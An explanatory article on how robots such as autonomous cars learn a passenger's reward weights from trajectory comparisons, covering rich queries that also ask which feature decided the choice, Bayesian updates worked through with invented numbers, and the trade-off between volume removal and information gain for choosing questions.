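# Feature questions added to trajectory comparisons in robot reward learning

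## Learning a robot's reward from trajectory comparisons

Robot reward learning is the study of how a robot can infer from a person's feedback what that person wants it to do. In a comparison, a common form of feedback, the robot shows two ways of carrying out a task and the person picks the better one. People find these questions fairly easy, but each answer carries little information. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, proposed adding a second question about which feature of the behaviour decided the choice, and later methods use features in other ways. All of these methods build on the same approach to learning from plain comparisons.

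A robot of this kind looks for the behaviour that scores highest under a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour a number. Engineers who write this function by hand can end up rewarding behaviour they didn't intend. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) recounts how a simulated robot given the task of sliding a block along a table learned to slide the whole table, and how a simulated car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles. Sometimes there is also no single right function, since how a car should drive, for example, depends on who is in it.

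### Trajectories, features and weights

An autonomous car, for example, may have to learn one passenger's driving style. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the car passes through (position, heading, velocity) during a stretch of driving, together with the steering and acceleration at each step. A *feature* is a measurable property of a trajectory. Basu, Singhal and Dragan used seven for driving: closeness to the lane centre, closeness to the road's edge, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, use of the right-hand lane and reversing. Adding up each feature over the trajectory $\xi$ gives a list of totals, $\Phi(\xi)$.

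The passenger's taste then comes down to a list of *reward weights*, $\theta$, one number per feature, and the reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum:

$$R(\xi) = \theta\cdot\Phi(\xi) = \theta_1\Phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

A positive weight on speed means that the passenger likes speed, a negative weight means they dislike it, and a zero weight means they don't care. Which trajectory is better depends only on the proportions between the weights, because doubling every weight doubles every reward without changing the order of the trajectories. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) therefore restrict the weights to vectors of length at most 1 in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*.

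The linear form restricts which preferences a reward can describe. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, give the example of a robot playing a variant of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount to the user. If the reward can be a nonlinear function of the shot's speed and angle, those two features are enough to describe any such preference. A linear reward needs many more features, such as the distance to every target. But neural-network rewards typically need tens of thousands of comparisons, which is too many to ask of a car's user. Linear weights keep the number of unknowns small and each feature's contribution to the total separate. Without that separation, it would be hard to say what "the feature that decided it" means.

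### Why watching the person drive is not enough

One way to find the weights is to have the passenger drive. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a person demonstrates the task, and an algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstration is as close to optimal as possible. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that the method relies on people giving near-optimal demonstrations, which they rarely do.

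Some robots are hard to operate. Palan and colleagues asked 15 people to teach a Fetch robot, which has a seven-jointed arm, to reach for a goal while keeping low and clear of an obstacle. Everyone trained it twice, once with five demonstrations given by keyboard and once with a single demonstration plus 15 comparisons. Many struggled with the keyboard. The robot trained only on demonstrations often made no attempt to reach the goal, in several cases because the algorithm had put far too much weight on avoiding collisions. Participants judged the robot trained with comparisons better at the task (p = 0.02), but they did not rate its training as easier, and several complained about the roughly 45 seconds it took to generate each query. The result counts against relying on demonstrations alone, but it doesn't show that comparisons do better by themselves, since both systems used at least one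 demonstration.

A car is easy to operate, but people may not want to be driven the way they drive. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulator through 14 traffic situations. At a later session, the students rode as passengers through some of those situations in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own. The researchers had smoothed the replay of each student's own driving and changed the scenery so that the student wouldn't recognise it. Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012).

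Participants also often failed to recognize their own driving style. Depending on the situation, 80 to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% misidentified their own style. The correlation was 0.86 between preferred and perceived style, and 0.40 between perceived and actual style. A passenger who asks a car to "just drive like me" may therefore want a style that doesn't appear in any recording of their driving.

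This was a small study that offered only four driving styles and used a simulator that did not move. The effect was also not uniform. In one lane-changing task, several participants had driven more defensively than any style on offer, and the average choice was more aggressive than the average participant's own driving. Later work has not fully settled whether people prefer a car that drives as they do. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a simulator with a motion system and rural roads. The 32 people who finished (ten dropped out with motion sickness) tended to prefer a more passive style, and the study could not confirm that people prefer a copy of their own driving. In contrast, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) write in *Should my automated car drive as I do?* that earlier studies agree that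 a car that mimics its driver has benefits such as comfort.

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, cite findings on both sides of whether people want a car to drive as they do, and call the research inconclusive. They avoid the problem by learning from the moments when a driver presses a pedal to overrule the assistance system, so that the feedback concerns the system's driving and not the driver's. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, use preference learning to identify a user's driving style, but still assume that users want the car to match their own habits.

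Some people want to be driven differently from how they drive, and recordings of their driving don't show which people these are. This is reason enough not to rely on demonstrations, even if not everyone wants a timid car.

### The comparison query

Comparisons avoid both difficulties, because the passenger only has to watch. In a *comparison query*, the car shows two trajectories, A and B, and asks which one the passenger prefers. Both normally start from the same state and in the same traffic, so only the car's behaviour differs. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed such queries for driving among other moving cars. They chose comparisons partly because people find it hard to put a number on a trajectory. Most people can say which of two overtaking manoeuvres they liked better, but would struggle to score one 7.3 and the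 other 5.8.

People also make mistakes, or hesitate between two options that are nearly as good. The usual way to allow for this is the *noisy-rational* model, which Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe as a common model of human behaviour (in a paper that sets out to rethink it). Under this model the chance that someone picks a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two trajectories, the probability of picking A is

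$$P(A \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the *rationality coefficient*, which measures how reliably the answers follow the person's weights. At $\beta = 0$ the answer is a coin toss whatever the trajectories. As $\beta$ grows, the person picks the higher reward more and more surely. (Making all the weights longer has the same effect as raising $\beta$, another reason to fix a limit on their length.)

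The formula depends only on the difference in reward between the two trajectories, so when their rewards are close, even a careful person's answers are noisy. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could answer reliably.

### One update, worked through

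The car doesn't settle on a single set of weights. It keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over all the weight vectors it considers possible, and revises it after each answer by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, P(\text{answer} \mid \theta)$$

The update multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely the answer would be if that candidate were correct, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

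Here is one such step with invented numbers. The car is behind a slow lorry. In trajectory A it overtakes quickly and passes close, while in trajectory B it hangs back. The only two features are speed and distance to other cars, with totals of (5, 1) for A and (3, 4) for B. The car's prior gives equal probability to two kinds of passenger, a brisk one with weights (0.9, 0.1) and a cautious one with weights (0.4, 0.6). Let $\beta = 1$. The passenger picks B.

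| Candidate | R(A) | R(B) | Chance of picking B | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk (0.9, 0.1) | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Cautious (0.4, 0.6) | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

For the brisk passenger, A is better by 1.5, so the chance of picking B is $1/(1 + e^{1.5})$, or 0.18. For the cautious passenger, B is better by 1.0, so the chance is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.73. Multiplying each by its prior probability of one half gives 0.09 and 0.37. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a 20% probability that the passenger is brisk and 80% that the passenger is cautious.

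The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, the same answer would raise the cautious candidate's probability above 99.9%, and with $\beta = 0$ the belief would not change at all. If an engineer sets $\beta$ too high, one mistaken answer from a brisk passenger would nearly rule out the correct candidate, and it would take further answers to restore its probability.

### How little one answer tells

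Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues note that an answer with two possible values gives "at most 1 bit of information", the amount learned from one toss of a fair coin. Most answers give less. Before the lorry question, the car had two equally likely candidates, which is one bit of uncertainty. Afterwards it had about 0.72 bits, so the answer gave about 0.28 bits. If the passenger cannot tell two trajectories apart, the answer gives almost no information, because any weights would explain it. Much of the research in this field therefore concerns which pair to show next.

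If each of the seven driving weights had just ten possible values, there would be ten million combinations. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so finding the right combination would take 24 answers even if the passenger never made a mistake and every question split the remaining combinations exactly in half.

A demonstration gives much more information than a comparison, since it shows an action at every time step. In simulated driving, Palan and colleagues found that one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons brought the learned weights as close to the true ones as 30 comparisons without a demonstration. This result somewhat overstates the value of demonstrations, because an optimiser that knew the true weights produced them. On the simulated arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, starting from three demonstrations worked less well than starting from one.

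The deeper problem with a comparison is that many different weights can explain the same choice. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh write a noise-free choice as a single inequality, in which the weights times the difference in features must be positive. For the passenger who picked B, that means three times the weight on distance is greater than twice the weight on speed. Exactly half of all weight vectors of length up to 1 satisfy this, and they describe very different preferences.

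A third candidate in the example is a passenger with weights (−0.5, 0), who dislikes speed and doesn't care how close the car gets to the lorry. For this passenger R(A) is −2.5 and R(B) is −1.5, so B is better by 1.0. B is also better by 1.0 for the cautious passenger, who likes speed but likes distance more. Both therefore pick B with probability 0.73, and repeating the lorry question would never change the odds between these two candidates, even though on an empty road the cautious passenger would want to go faster and the other would want to go slower.

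Another pair of trajectories, differing only in speed, would distinguish the two passengers, but this would take another question. The passenger may already know what the car is missing. If asked about the lorry, the cautious passenger would presumably mention the gap, and the other the speed. One participant in the robot-arm study found it hard to work out what the comparisons were meant to test, and wished the system would point out, for instance, which trajectory avoided collisions better. This participant was already thinking in terms of features, but could only answer by choosing a trajectory, without telling the robot why.

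## Asking which feature made the difference

Researchers in text classification faced this problem before roboticists did. Someone who wants a program to sort news stories can label each one as on or off topic, but the program must still work out which of thousands of words mattered. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, let the person identify useful words as well. In each round, the person labeled one document, then looked at ten words or short phrases and marked those they thought would help tell the two classes apart.

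Most of the volunteers felt they knew little about the topics, but they were good at picking out useful features. The researchers ranked the features for each of five sorting problems using all the labelled documents, and took the top 20 as the right answers. On average, 58% of the features a volunteer marked were in the top 20, and volunteers found 65% of the top 20. The figures for a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents were 35% and 38%. Volunteers took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a feature and 14.3 seconds to judge a document. One volunteer without a finance background kept confusing news of company earnings with news of acquisitions, yet missed only six of the 20 useful words for the earnings topic. Some knowledge still helped, as someone passed over "ct" without realising that it stood for cents.

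The system multiplied the count of every marked word by ten and retrained the classifier, which pushed the classifier to rely on those words. In simulations built from the volunteers' marks, with seven labelled documents, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) rose from 0.04 to 0.60 for stories about Hurricane Mitch, and from 0.49 to 0.60 for telling baseball from hockey. But the factor of ten came from a quick test on three topics, not from a model of how people answer, so the system had no principled way to decide how far to trust a mark. Volunteers also marked words only as separating the two classes, without specifying which class each word pointed to, so the classifier had to learn that from the labelled documents.

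Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, extended feature questions to robots that learn skills. In their example, a robot arm learns to pour water from a bottle into a cup, and estimates from five demonstrations which positions pouring can start from. It can then ask, "Does height matter at the start of pouring?" If the teacher answers no, the robot can try starting heights far from any in the demonstrations. Cakmak and Thomaz warned that many of a robot's variables, such as its orientation around an axis of an external coordinate frame, would mean little to an inexperienced teacher. They suggested that the robot could demonstrate a variable by moving back and forth along it while keeping the others fixed. They also expected people to answer a follow-up question more readily than an unconnected one, which is a reason to ask about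 features straight after a comparison.

A year later, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) studied such questions with people in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*. They first had 12 people learn four tasks from videos and question the experimenter about them. Of these questions, 82% were about features of the task, and the rest asked for a demonstration or for a verdict on an attempt. Only 28% of the feature questions asked whether a feature mattered. Most asked whether a feature had to have, or could have, a particular value.

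In their second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot three kitchen skills and answered its questions. Thirteen considered the feature questions the smartest, but ten found it easiest to judge whether the robot had performed a skill correctly. Answering a feature question took 7.2 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 for judging a performance and 24.1 for giving a new demonstration. Much of the gap between the first two came from a few people who needed the experimenter to repeat a feature question. Without them, the average for feature questions was 4.1 seconds. The researchers paired each type of question with only one skill and scripted the questions in advance, so some of these differences may be due to the skill or the wording.

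How well people pick out features also depends on what the features are. Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2018), in *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, asked 30 people to help a robot sort groceries into four classes. The 84 candidate features ranged from an object's average colour to the positions of the robot's own joints. When the robot had few training examples, it sorted more accurately with the features people chose than with those an algorithm chose. In follow-up tests on three other tasks, people chose useful features only when they could recognise what the features meant. People should recognise speed and distance to other cars, but might not recognise what a robot's joint angles mean.

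### The rich query

Basu and colleagues brought feature questions into reward learning by attaching them to comparisons, whereas the earlier questions did not concern preferences. A *rich query* is a comparison query followed by the question of which feature is "most responsible for the difference in your preference". The passenger picks one feature from the list or, in some versions, answers "I don't know".

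The second half of a rich query concerns one pair of trajectories, whereas whether height matters for pouring is a question about the whole task. A passenger may care most about distance to other cars, but if both trajectories keep the same distance, something else must have decided the choice. The answer therefore depends on each feature's weight multiplied by how much that feature differs between A and B.

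Basu and colleagues assume that the passenger tends to name the feature with the largest product, with errors of the same kind as in a comparison. The chance of naming feature $f$ is

$$P(f \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta_f\,\theta_f\,|\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B)|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta_f\,\theta_i\,|\Phi_i(A) - \Phi_i(B)|}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the features. This is a *softmax*, which turns a list of scores into probabilities and gives most of the probability to the highest score. The noisy-rational model of comparisons is the same formula with two options. Feature answers get their own rationality coefficient, $\beta_f$, because people may be better or worse at explaining a choice than at making it. At $\beta_f = 0$ the second question adds nothing.

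To get the probability of the whole answer, Basu and colleagues multiply the two parts. If $c$ is the trajectory the passenger picks and $f$ the feature they name, then

$$P(c, f \mid \theta) = P(c \mid \theta)\,P(f \mid \theta)$$

The answer to the feature question enters Bayes' rule just as a plain comparison does. This improves on multiplying marked words by ten because both answers are evidence about the same weights, and the passenger's assumed reliability determines how far each can shift the belief.

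### A worked example

Suppose trajectory A is faster than B and stays further from other cars. The difference is 1 for speed (feature 1) and 0.5 for distance (feature 2). The car's prior gives equal probability to a passenger who cares mostly about speed, with weights (0.9, 0.3), and one who cares mostly about distance, with weights (0.3, 0.9). Both rationality coefficients are 2. The passenger picks A and names speed as the feature that made the difference.

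For the first candidate, A is better by 0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.05, so the chance of picking A is $1/(1 + e^{-2.1})$, or 0.89. For the second, A is better by 0.3 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the chance is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or 0.82. These chances are so close that choosing A raises the first candidate's probability only from 0.50 to 0.52.

The calculation for the feature answer uses the same products but doesn't add them up. For the first candidate, speed contributes 0.9 and distance 0.15, so the chance of naming speed is $e^{1.8}/(e^{1.8} + e^{0.3})$, or 0.82. For the second, speed contributes 0.3 and distance 0.45, so the chance is $e^{0.6}/(e^{0.6} + e^{0.9})$, or 0.43. Multiplying the belief in each candidate by its chance and rescaling raises the belief in the first candidate to 0.68.

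| Candidate | Chance of picking A | Belief after A | Chance of naming speed | Belief after A and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly speed (0.9, 0.3) | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Mostly distance (0.3, 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

If the passenger had picked A and named distance, the first candidate would have fallen to 0.26.

The comparison adds so little here because A is better on both speed and distance, so both candidates score it higher. Their totals are similar, but they differ in how much each feature contributes, which is what the feature question is about. The expected information was about 0.008 bits from this comparison and 0.12 bits from the feature question. This pair makes the feature question look more useful than it would with some other pairs. If A had been better on speed and worse on distance, the comparison alone would have separated the two candidates.

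A feature answer also depends on how much the trajectories differ in each feature. Suppose both weights were already known to be positive and the passenger never made mistakes. The choice of A would then add no information. If the passenger named speed, the weight on speed would have to be at least half the weight on distance, which is true of 70% of the possible directions of the weight vector. Naming distance would leave only the other 30%, because the trajectories differ half as much in distance as in speed, so distance needs more than twice the weight to be the deciding feature.

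With seven features, a rich query has 14 possible answers (two trajectories times seven features), so it can yield at most $\log_2 14$, or about 3.8 bits: 1 from the comparison and 2.8 from the feature question. At that rate, seven rich queries could single out one of the ten million combinations of weights, which takes 24 plain comparisons. If each rich query counts as two questions, the total is 14 questions instead of 24. But a query reaches the maximum only if the car assigns equal probability to all 14 answers and the weights fully determine the answer. The rich query in the worked example yields about 0.13 bits.

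### When the passenger dislikes a feature

The feature formula as printed has a flaw. It takes the absolute value of the difference between the trajectories but keeps the sign of the weight. A feature the passenger strongly dislikes therefore gets a large negative product, and the formula gives it a lower probability of being named than a feature the passenger doesn't care about.

This makes the feature question useless in a case where it ought to help most. The comparison behind the lorry could not distinguish the cautious passenger, with weights (0.4, 0.6) on speed and distance, from the one who dislikes speed, with weights (−0.5, 0). The two trajectories differ by 2 in speed and by 3 in distance. The cautious passenger's products of weight and difference are 0.8 and 1.8, so with $\beta_f = 1$ the chance of naming distance is 0.73. For the passenger who dislikes speed, the products are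 −1 and 0, which also give 0.73, so the answer would not help the car tell the two passengers apart.

Taking the absolute value of the whole product fixes this:

$$P(f \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta_f\,|\theta_f\,(\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B))|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta_f\,|\theta_i\,(\Phi_i(A) - \Phi_i(B))|}}$$

For the second passenger, who dislikes speed, the products become 1 and 0, and the chance of naming speed is 0.73, compared with 0.27 for the cautious passenger. If the car thought the two passengers equally likely before asking, the answer "speed" would raise its probability for the second passenger to 73%.

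This is very probably what Basu and colleagues meant, because their formula for estimating $\beta_f$ from pilot users' answers puts the weight inside the absolute value. Basu's doctoral dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (2019), repeats both versions without reconciling them, but its discussion of the model refers to the absolute value of the *weighted* difference.

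The printed formula would also be wrong for passengers with ordinary tastes. Basu computes the feature for other cars as a bell-shaped function of the distance to them, which is largest when the cars are closest. A passenger who wants to keep clear of traffic would have a negative weight on this feature, so the formula predicts that they would rarely give it as their reason. The problem might not show up in a simulation where the passengers answer by the same formula that the learner assumes. Real passengers presumably don't answer that way. The worked example gives the same result under either version because all its weights are positive.

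Because of the absolute value, a feature answer alone doesn't show whether the passenger likes or dislikes the feature, much as a marked word had no direction in text classification. The direction has to come from the comparison. If a passenger picks the slower trajectory and names speed, they probably dislike speed. This inference would be certain with only two features and no mistakes, since the larger contribution would always decide the total, but with seven features the other six can add up to more than the largest one.

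### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the answers are independent once the weights are fixed. If the car already had the passenger's weights, their choice of trajectory would not change its prediction of which feature they will name. Basu calls this a design choice. Its advantage is that people can get the comparison wrong and still give a useful feature answer. If the cautious passenger behind the lorry picks A by mistake but then names distance, the car still learns that distance matters to them.

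The disadvantage is that the car can count one piece of evidence twice. In the lorry example, with the two original candidates, brisk (0.9, 0.1) and cautious (0.4, 0.6), the passenger's choice of B raised the probability of the cautious candidate to 80%. Both candidates give positive weight to speed and distance, and A is better on speed and B on distance. Distance is therefore the only sensible reason for picking B, whichever candidate is right, so the car should learn nothing more from hearing it. Under the independence assumption, though, the answer "distance" raises the cautious candidate's probability from 80% to 94%.

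Whether that jump is justified depends on what the passenger does when asked for a reason. Someone who thinks the whole situation through afresh gives the car a second, partly independent reading of their weights, and the car is right to use it. If they only look for a reason that fits the choice they have just made, the second answer repeats the first and the car becomes overconfident. (The worked example avoids the problem, because A was better on both features and either could have been the reason.)

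Basu mentions an alternative in which the feature answer depends on the comparison answer. A passenger would then be likely to name a feature only if it counted in favour of the trajectory they picked. For the brisk and cautious candidates, a strict version of this rule would leave the belief at 80%, as it should. It would also make some answers more informative. "B, because of speed" would rule out the cautious candidate, who likes speed and so couldn't sensibly give it as a reason for picking the slower trajectory. That would leave the passenger who dislikes speed, whereas the independent model, with absolute values, still gives the cautious candidate a probability of 27%.

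But the strict rule handles slips badly. If the cautious passenger picks A by mistake and names distance, the car has to conclude that they enjoy passing close to lorries. An intermediate rule, in which people usually give a reason that fits their choice, might describe people better than either of the two. It would need another number for how often the reason fits, and someone would have to estimate that from real answers.

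A lapse of attention can also affect both answers. A passenger who happened to watch only the car's speed will choose by speed and then name speed, even if distance matters just as much to them. The independent model treats this as two separate signs that speed matters. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds attention into the comparison by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient in each question and setting that coefficient to zero if the person ignored the feature.

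### Ties between features

The passenger can name only one feature, even when several mattered equally. For example, suppose a passenger has weights (0.45, 0.9) and compares the trajectories from the worked example, which differ by 1 in speed and 0.5 in distance. Speed and distance each contribute 0.45 to the preference for A, so with $\beta_f = 2$ the passenger names each with probability 0.5. The candidate with weights (0.9, 0.3) would name speed with probability 0.82, so if the passenger names speed, the answer favours this candidate over the passenger's true weights by about 1.6 to 1.

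Over many questions this evens out if the passenger chooses at random between tied features. One answer of "speed" and one of "distance" have a joint probability of 0.25 under the true weights and only 0.15 under the other candidate. But people may have a habit, such as naming whichever feature comes first in the list or is easiest to put into words. If this passenger named speed in five such ties in a row, the feature answers alone would favour the wrong candidate by about 12 to 1. Shuffling the list between questions would protect against the first habit but not the second.

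Ties also remove much of the extra information that a feature answer provides. If three of the seven features are tied in every question, the arbitrary choice among them accounts for 1.6 of the answer's maximum 2.8 bits.

The difficulty grows when features overlap. Basu derives the softmax from the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Two of the seven driving features, closeness to the lane centre and closeness to the road's edge, describe the car's position across the road. Suppose each contributes as much as speed does. The model then predicts that the passenger will name one of the two position features two-thirds of the time. But a passenger who thinks of position as a single consideration, as important as speed, would name speed half the time. The car would overestimate how much speed matters to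 them because the engineers listed position as two features. Letting people name several features at once, as some later methods do, would at least allow such a passenger to report a tie.

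## Choosing which trajectories to show

How much the car can learn from a rich query depends on the pair of trajectories. If every feature contributes about equally to the difference between them, the passenger's reason is close to arbitrary. The car also learns nothing from a question whose answer it can already predict. The simplest approach is to draw pairs at random. In *active* selection, the car uses its current belief to choose the most useful pair to show next.

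### Scoring a question by the volume it removes

Basu and colleagues first built a fixed pool of about 7,000 queries. They sampled reward functions, threw out implausible ones such as those that encourage crashing, and used 19 of the rest. They combined these with 40 environments, each with a starting state for the passenger's car and a path for one other car. Nineteen reward functions make 171 pairs, which gives 6,840 queries across the 40 environments. Every trajectory in the pool is the best one under some reward function, so comparing two of them in effect means comparing two driving styles.

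Before each question, the car does the following for every pair in the pool:

1. It predicts the probability of each of the 14 possible answers by averaging $P(c, f \mid \theta)$ over its belief. Call this $p_a$ for answer $a$.
2. It works out how much "volume" each answer would remove. In the Bayesian update, the total probability falls from 1 to $p_a$ before rescaling. The volume removed is the shortfall, $1 - p_a$.
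3. It weights each of these volumes by the probability of the answer and adds them up:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a p_a\,(1 - p_a) = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

The car then shows the pair with the highest score, updates its belief with the answer and starts again. It plans only one question ahead because planning a whole sequence would take far too much computation.

This rule, *volume removal*, came from work on plain comparisons. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes a version in which the car looks for the pair of trajectories that maximizes the smaller of the volumes the two answers would remove. The person's answer then removes at least that much, whichever trajectory they prefer. Basu and colleagues used the expected volume instead.

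The rule makes sense for a passenger who never makes mistakes. Each candidate then either predicts the answer with certainty or is ruled out, so the volume removed is the share of the belief that the answer eliminates. The best question splits the belief evenly among as many answers as possible.

With realistic noise, the pairs that Basu and colleagues' rule selected had small overall differences and differed on only a few features. They explain this as a way of making the feature answer more useful. Suppose two trajectories differ only in speed, by 1, and $\beta_f = 2$. Under the feature formula, a passenger with a weight of 0.9 on speed names speed with probability 0.50, and a passenger with a weight of 0.1 does so with probability 0.17. The answer is therefore evidence about the size of a single weight. (The formula also implies that half the time the first passenger names one of the six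 features on which the trajectories are the same, which a real passenger would hardly do.)

Pairs like this may also be easier to compare, and pilot users made fewer mistakes on them than on pairs chosen for plain comparisons. But the small differences between the trajectories may be a side effect of the score, which is highest when all the answers are equally likely. One way to make answers equally likely is to show two trajectories that are nearly the same.

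### Why two identical trajectories get the best score

Suppose A and B are the same trajectory. All the feature differences are zero, so every term in the feature formula is $e^0 = 1$. Whatever the passenger's weights, the model gives probability 1/2 to each trajectory and 1/7 to each feature, hence 1/14 to each of the 14 answers. The score is

$$1 - 14 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{14}\right)^2 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{14} \approx 0.93$$

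No pair can score higher, because the sum of the squares of 14 probabilities that add up to 1 is smallest when the probabilities are all equal. But the car learns nothing from the answer, even though it counts as removing 93% of the volume. Bayes' rule multiplies every candidate's probability by the same 1/14, and rescaling then restores the original probabilities.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues proved this for plain comparisons among $K$ trajectories, where the maximum is $1 - 1/K$. They argue that volume removal worked in earlier studies only because the search for the best pair usually stops short of the true maximum, at pairs that happen to be more informative. Basu and colleagues' pool also gives some protection because each query pairs the best trajectories for different reward functions, although two reward functions can share a best trajectory.

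Avoiding exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) gives examples from driving and from a robot that tosses objects, where volume removal selected options that were almost equally good or equally bad. Volume removal would select a question like the plate-reaching one, 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because it splits the range of speeds from 0 to 10 in half.

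### Information gain

An answer can be hard to predict because the candidates disagree about it, or because the passenger would be guessing. Volume removal gives credit for both. *Information gain* counts only the disagreement, by subtracting the passenger's uncertainty from the car's:

$$I = H(a) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(a \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. $H(a)$ is the car's uncertainty about the answer, given its belief. $H(a \mid \theta)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the passenger's weights were known, and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ averages this over the belief. The result equals the expected reduction in the car's uncertainty about the weights.

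For two identical trajectories, the car's uncertainty about a rich answer is $\log_2 14$, or 3.8 bits. Knowing the weights wouldn't help the car predict the answer, so the passenger's uncertainty is also 3.8 bits. The information gain is therefore zero, the lowest possible value.

The two rules can rank the same questions in opposite orders. Take the two equally likely passengers from the earlier example, with weights of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) on speed and distance, and both rationality coefficients at 2. With two features, a rich query has four possible answers.

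| Pair of trajectories | A minus B (speed, distance) | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | (0, 0) | 0.75 | 0 bits |
| A better on both features | (1, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.13 bits |
| A faster, B keeps more distance | (2, −2) | 0.63 | 0.79 bits |

Volume removal ranks the useless question first, while information gain ranks it last and strongly favours the pair of trajectories that makes the passenger weigh speed against distance.

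The figure of 0.79 bits in the last row is too high. The comparison alone provides 0.59 bits, and the rest is double counted because the calculation treats the feature answer as independent of the choice. This error makes the car favor pairs too strongly when the reason is obvious from the choice. Basu and colleagues mention information gain as an alternative to volume removal, but used only volume removal in their experiments. The evidence comparing the two rules comes from comparisons without feature questions.

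Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 people with random weights on each of four tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with a Fetch robot arm. On all four, the algorithm learned the weights faster when it chose questions by information gain rather than volume removal. With information gain, the simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. Information gain takes almost no extra computation because both scores use the same predicted answers.

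They then tested the rules on people, 15 in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. They rated the information-gain questions easier on every task (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced several questions whose options people couldn't tell apart, significantly more than information gain did in driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, people preferred the trajectory the robot had learned through information gain (p < 0.05). These results are good evidence that the flaw in volume removal matters in practice.

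Since the score is now in bits, an engineer can set it against the cost of asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop asking when even the best question comes out negative. One of their costs favours pairs that differ mainly on one feature, the same sort of pair that the 2018 rule tended to select. If $\Psi$ is the list of feature differences and $i^*$ the feature with the largest one, the cost is

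$$c = \epsilon - |\Psi_{i^*}| + \max_{j \neq i^*} |\Psi_j|$$

where the constant $\epsilon$ sets how soon the questions stop. They suggest that such pairs may be easier to interpret, but they tested this cost only in simulation.

### Where information gain falls short

Information gain gives equal value to removing uncertainty about any weight, so the robot can waste questions on exactly how much the passenger dislikes reversing, even if the car will hardly ever need to reverse. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) replaces uncertainty about the weights with a measure of how differently the robot would behave under two candidate sets of weights. The robot looks for the question after which two candidates drawn from its updated belief should agree most, for instance in how they rank trajectories. Once all the remaining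 candidates agree, further questions have no value, even if the weights are still uncertain.

In simulation, this method beat information gain when the robot had to use what it learned in a different setting. One test used comparisons of a Sawyer arm feeding a patient to learn a reward for a Jaco arm. The designer has to supply examples of the situations the robot will work in, which is easier for a feeding arm than for a car that may drive anywhere. *Asking Easy Questions* offered a proof that choosing one question at a time by information gain is close to the best possible sequence, but Ellis and colleagues, citing later work, note that information gain has no known theoretical guarantee.

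*APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes a related rule based on *regret*, the reward a person loses when the robot acts on the wrong weights. The rule picks two plausible sets of weights for which mistaking one for the other would lose a lot of reward, and shows the best trajectory for each. The robot must therefore be able to compute the best trajectory for any weights while the person waits.

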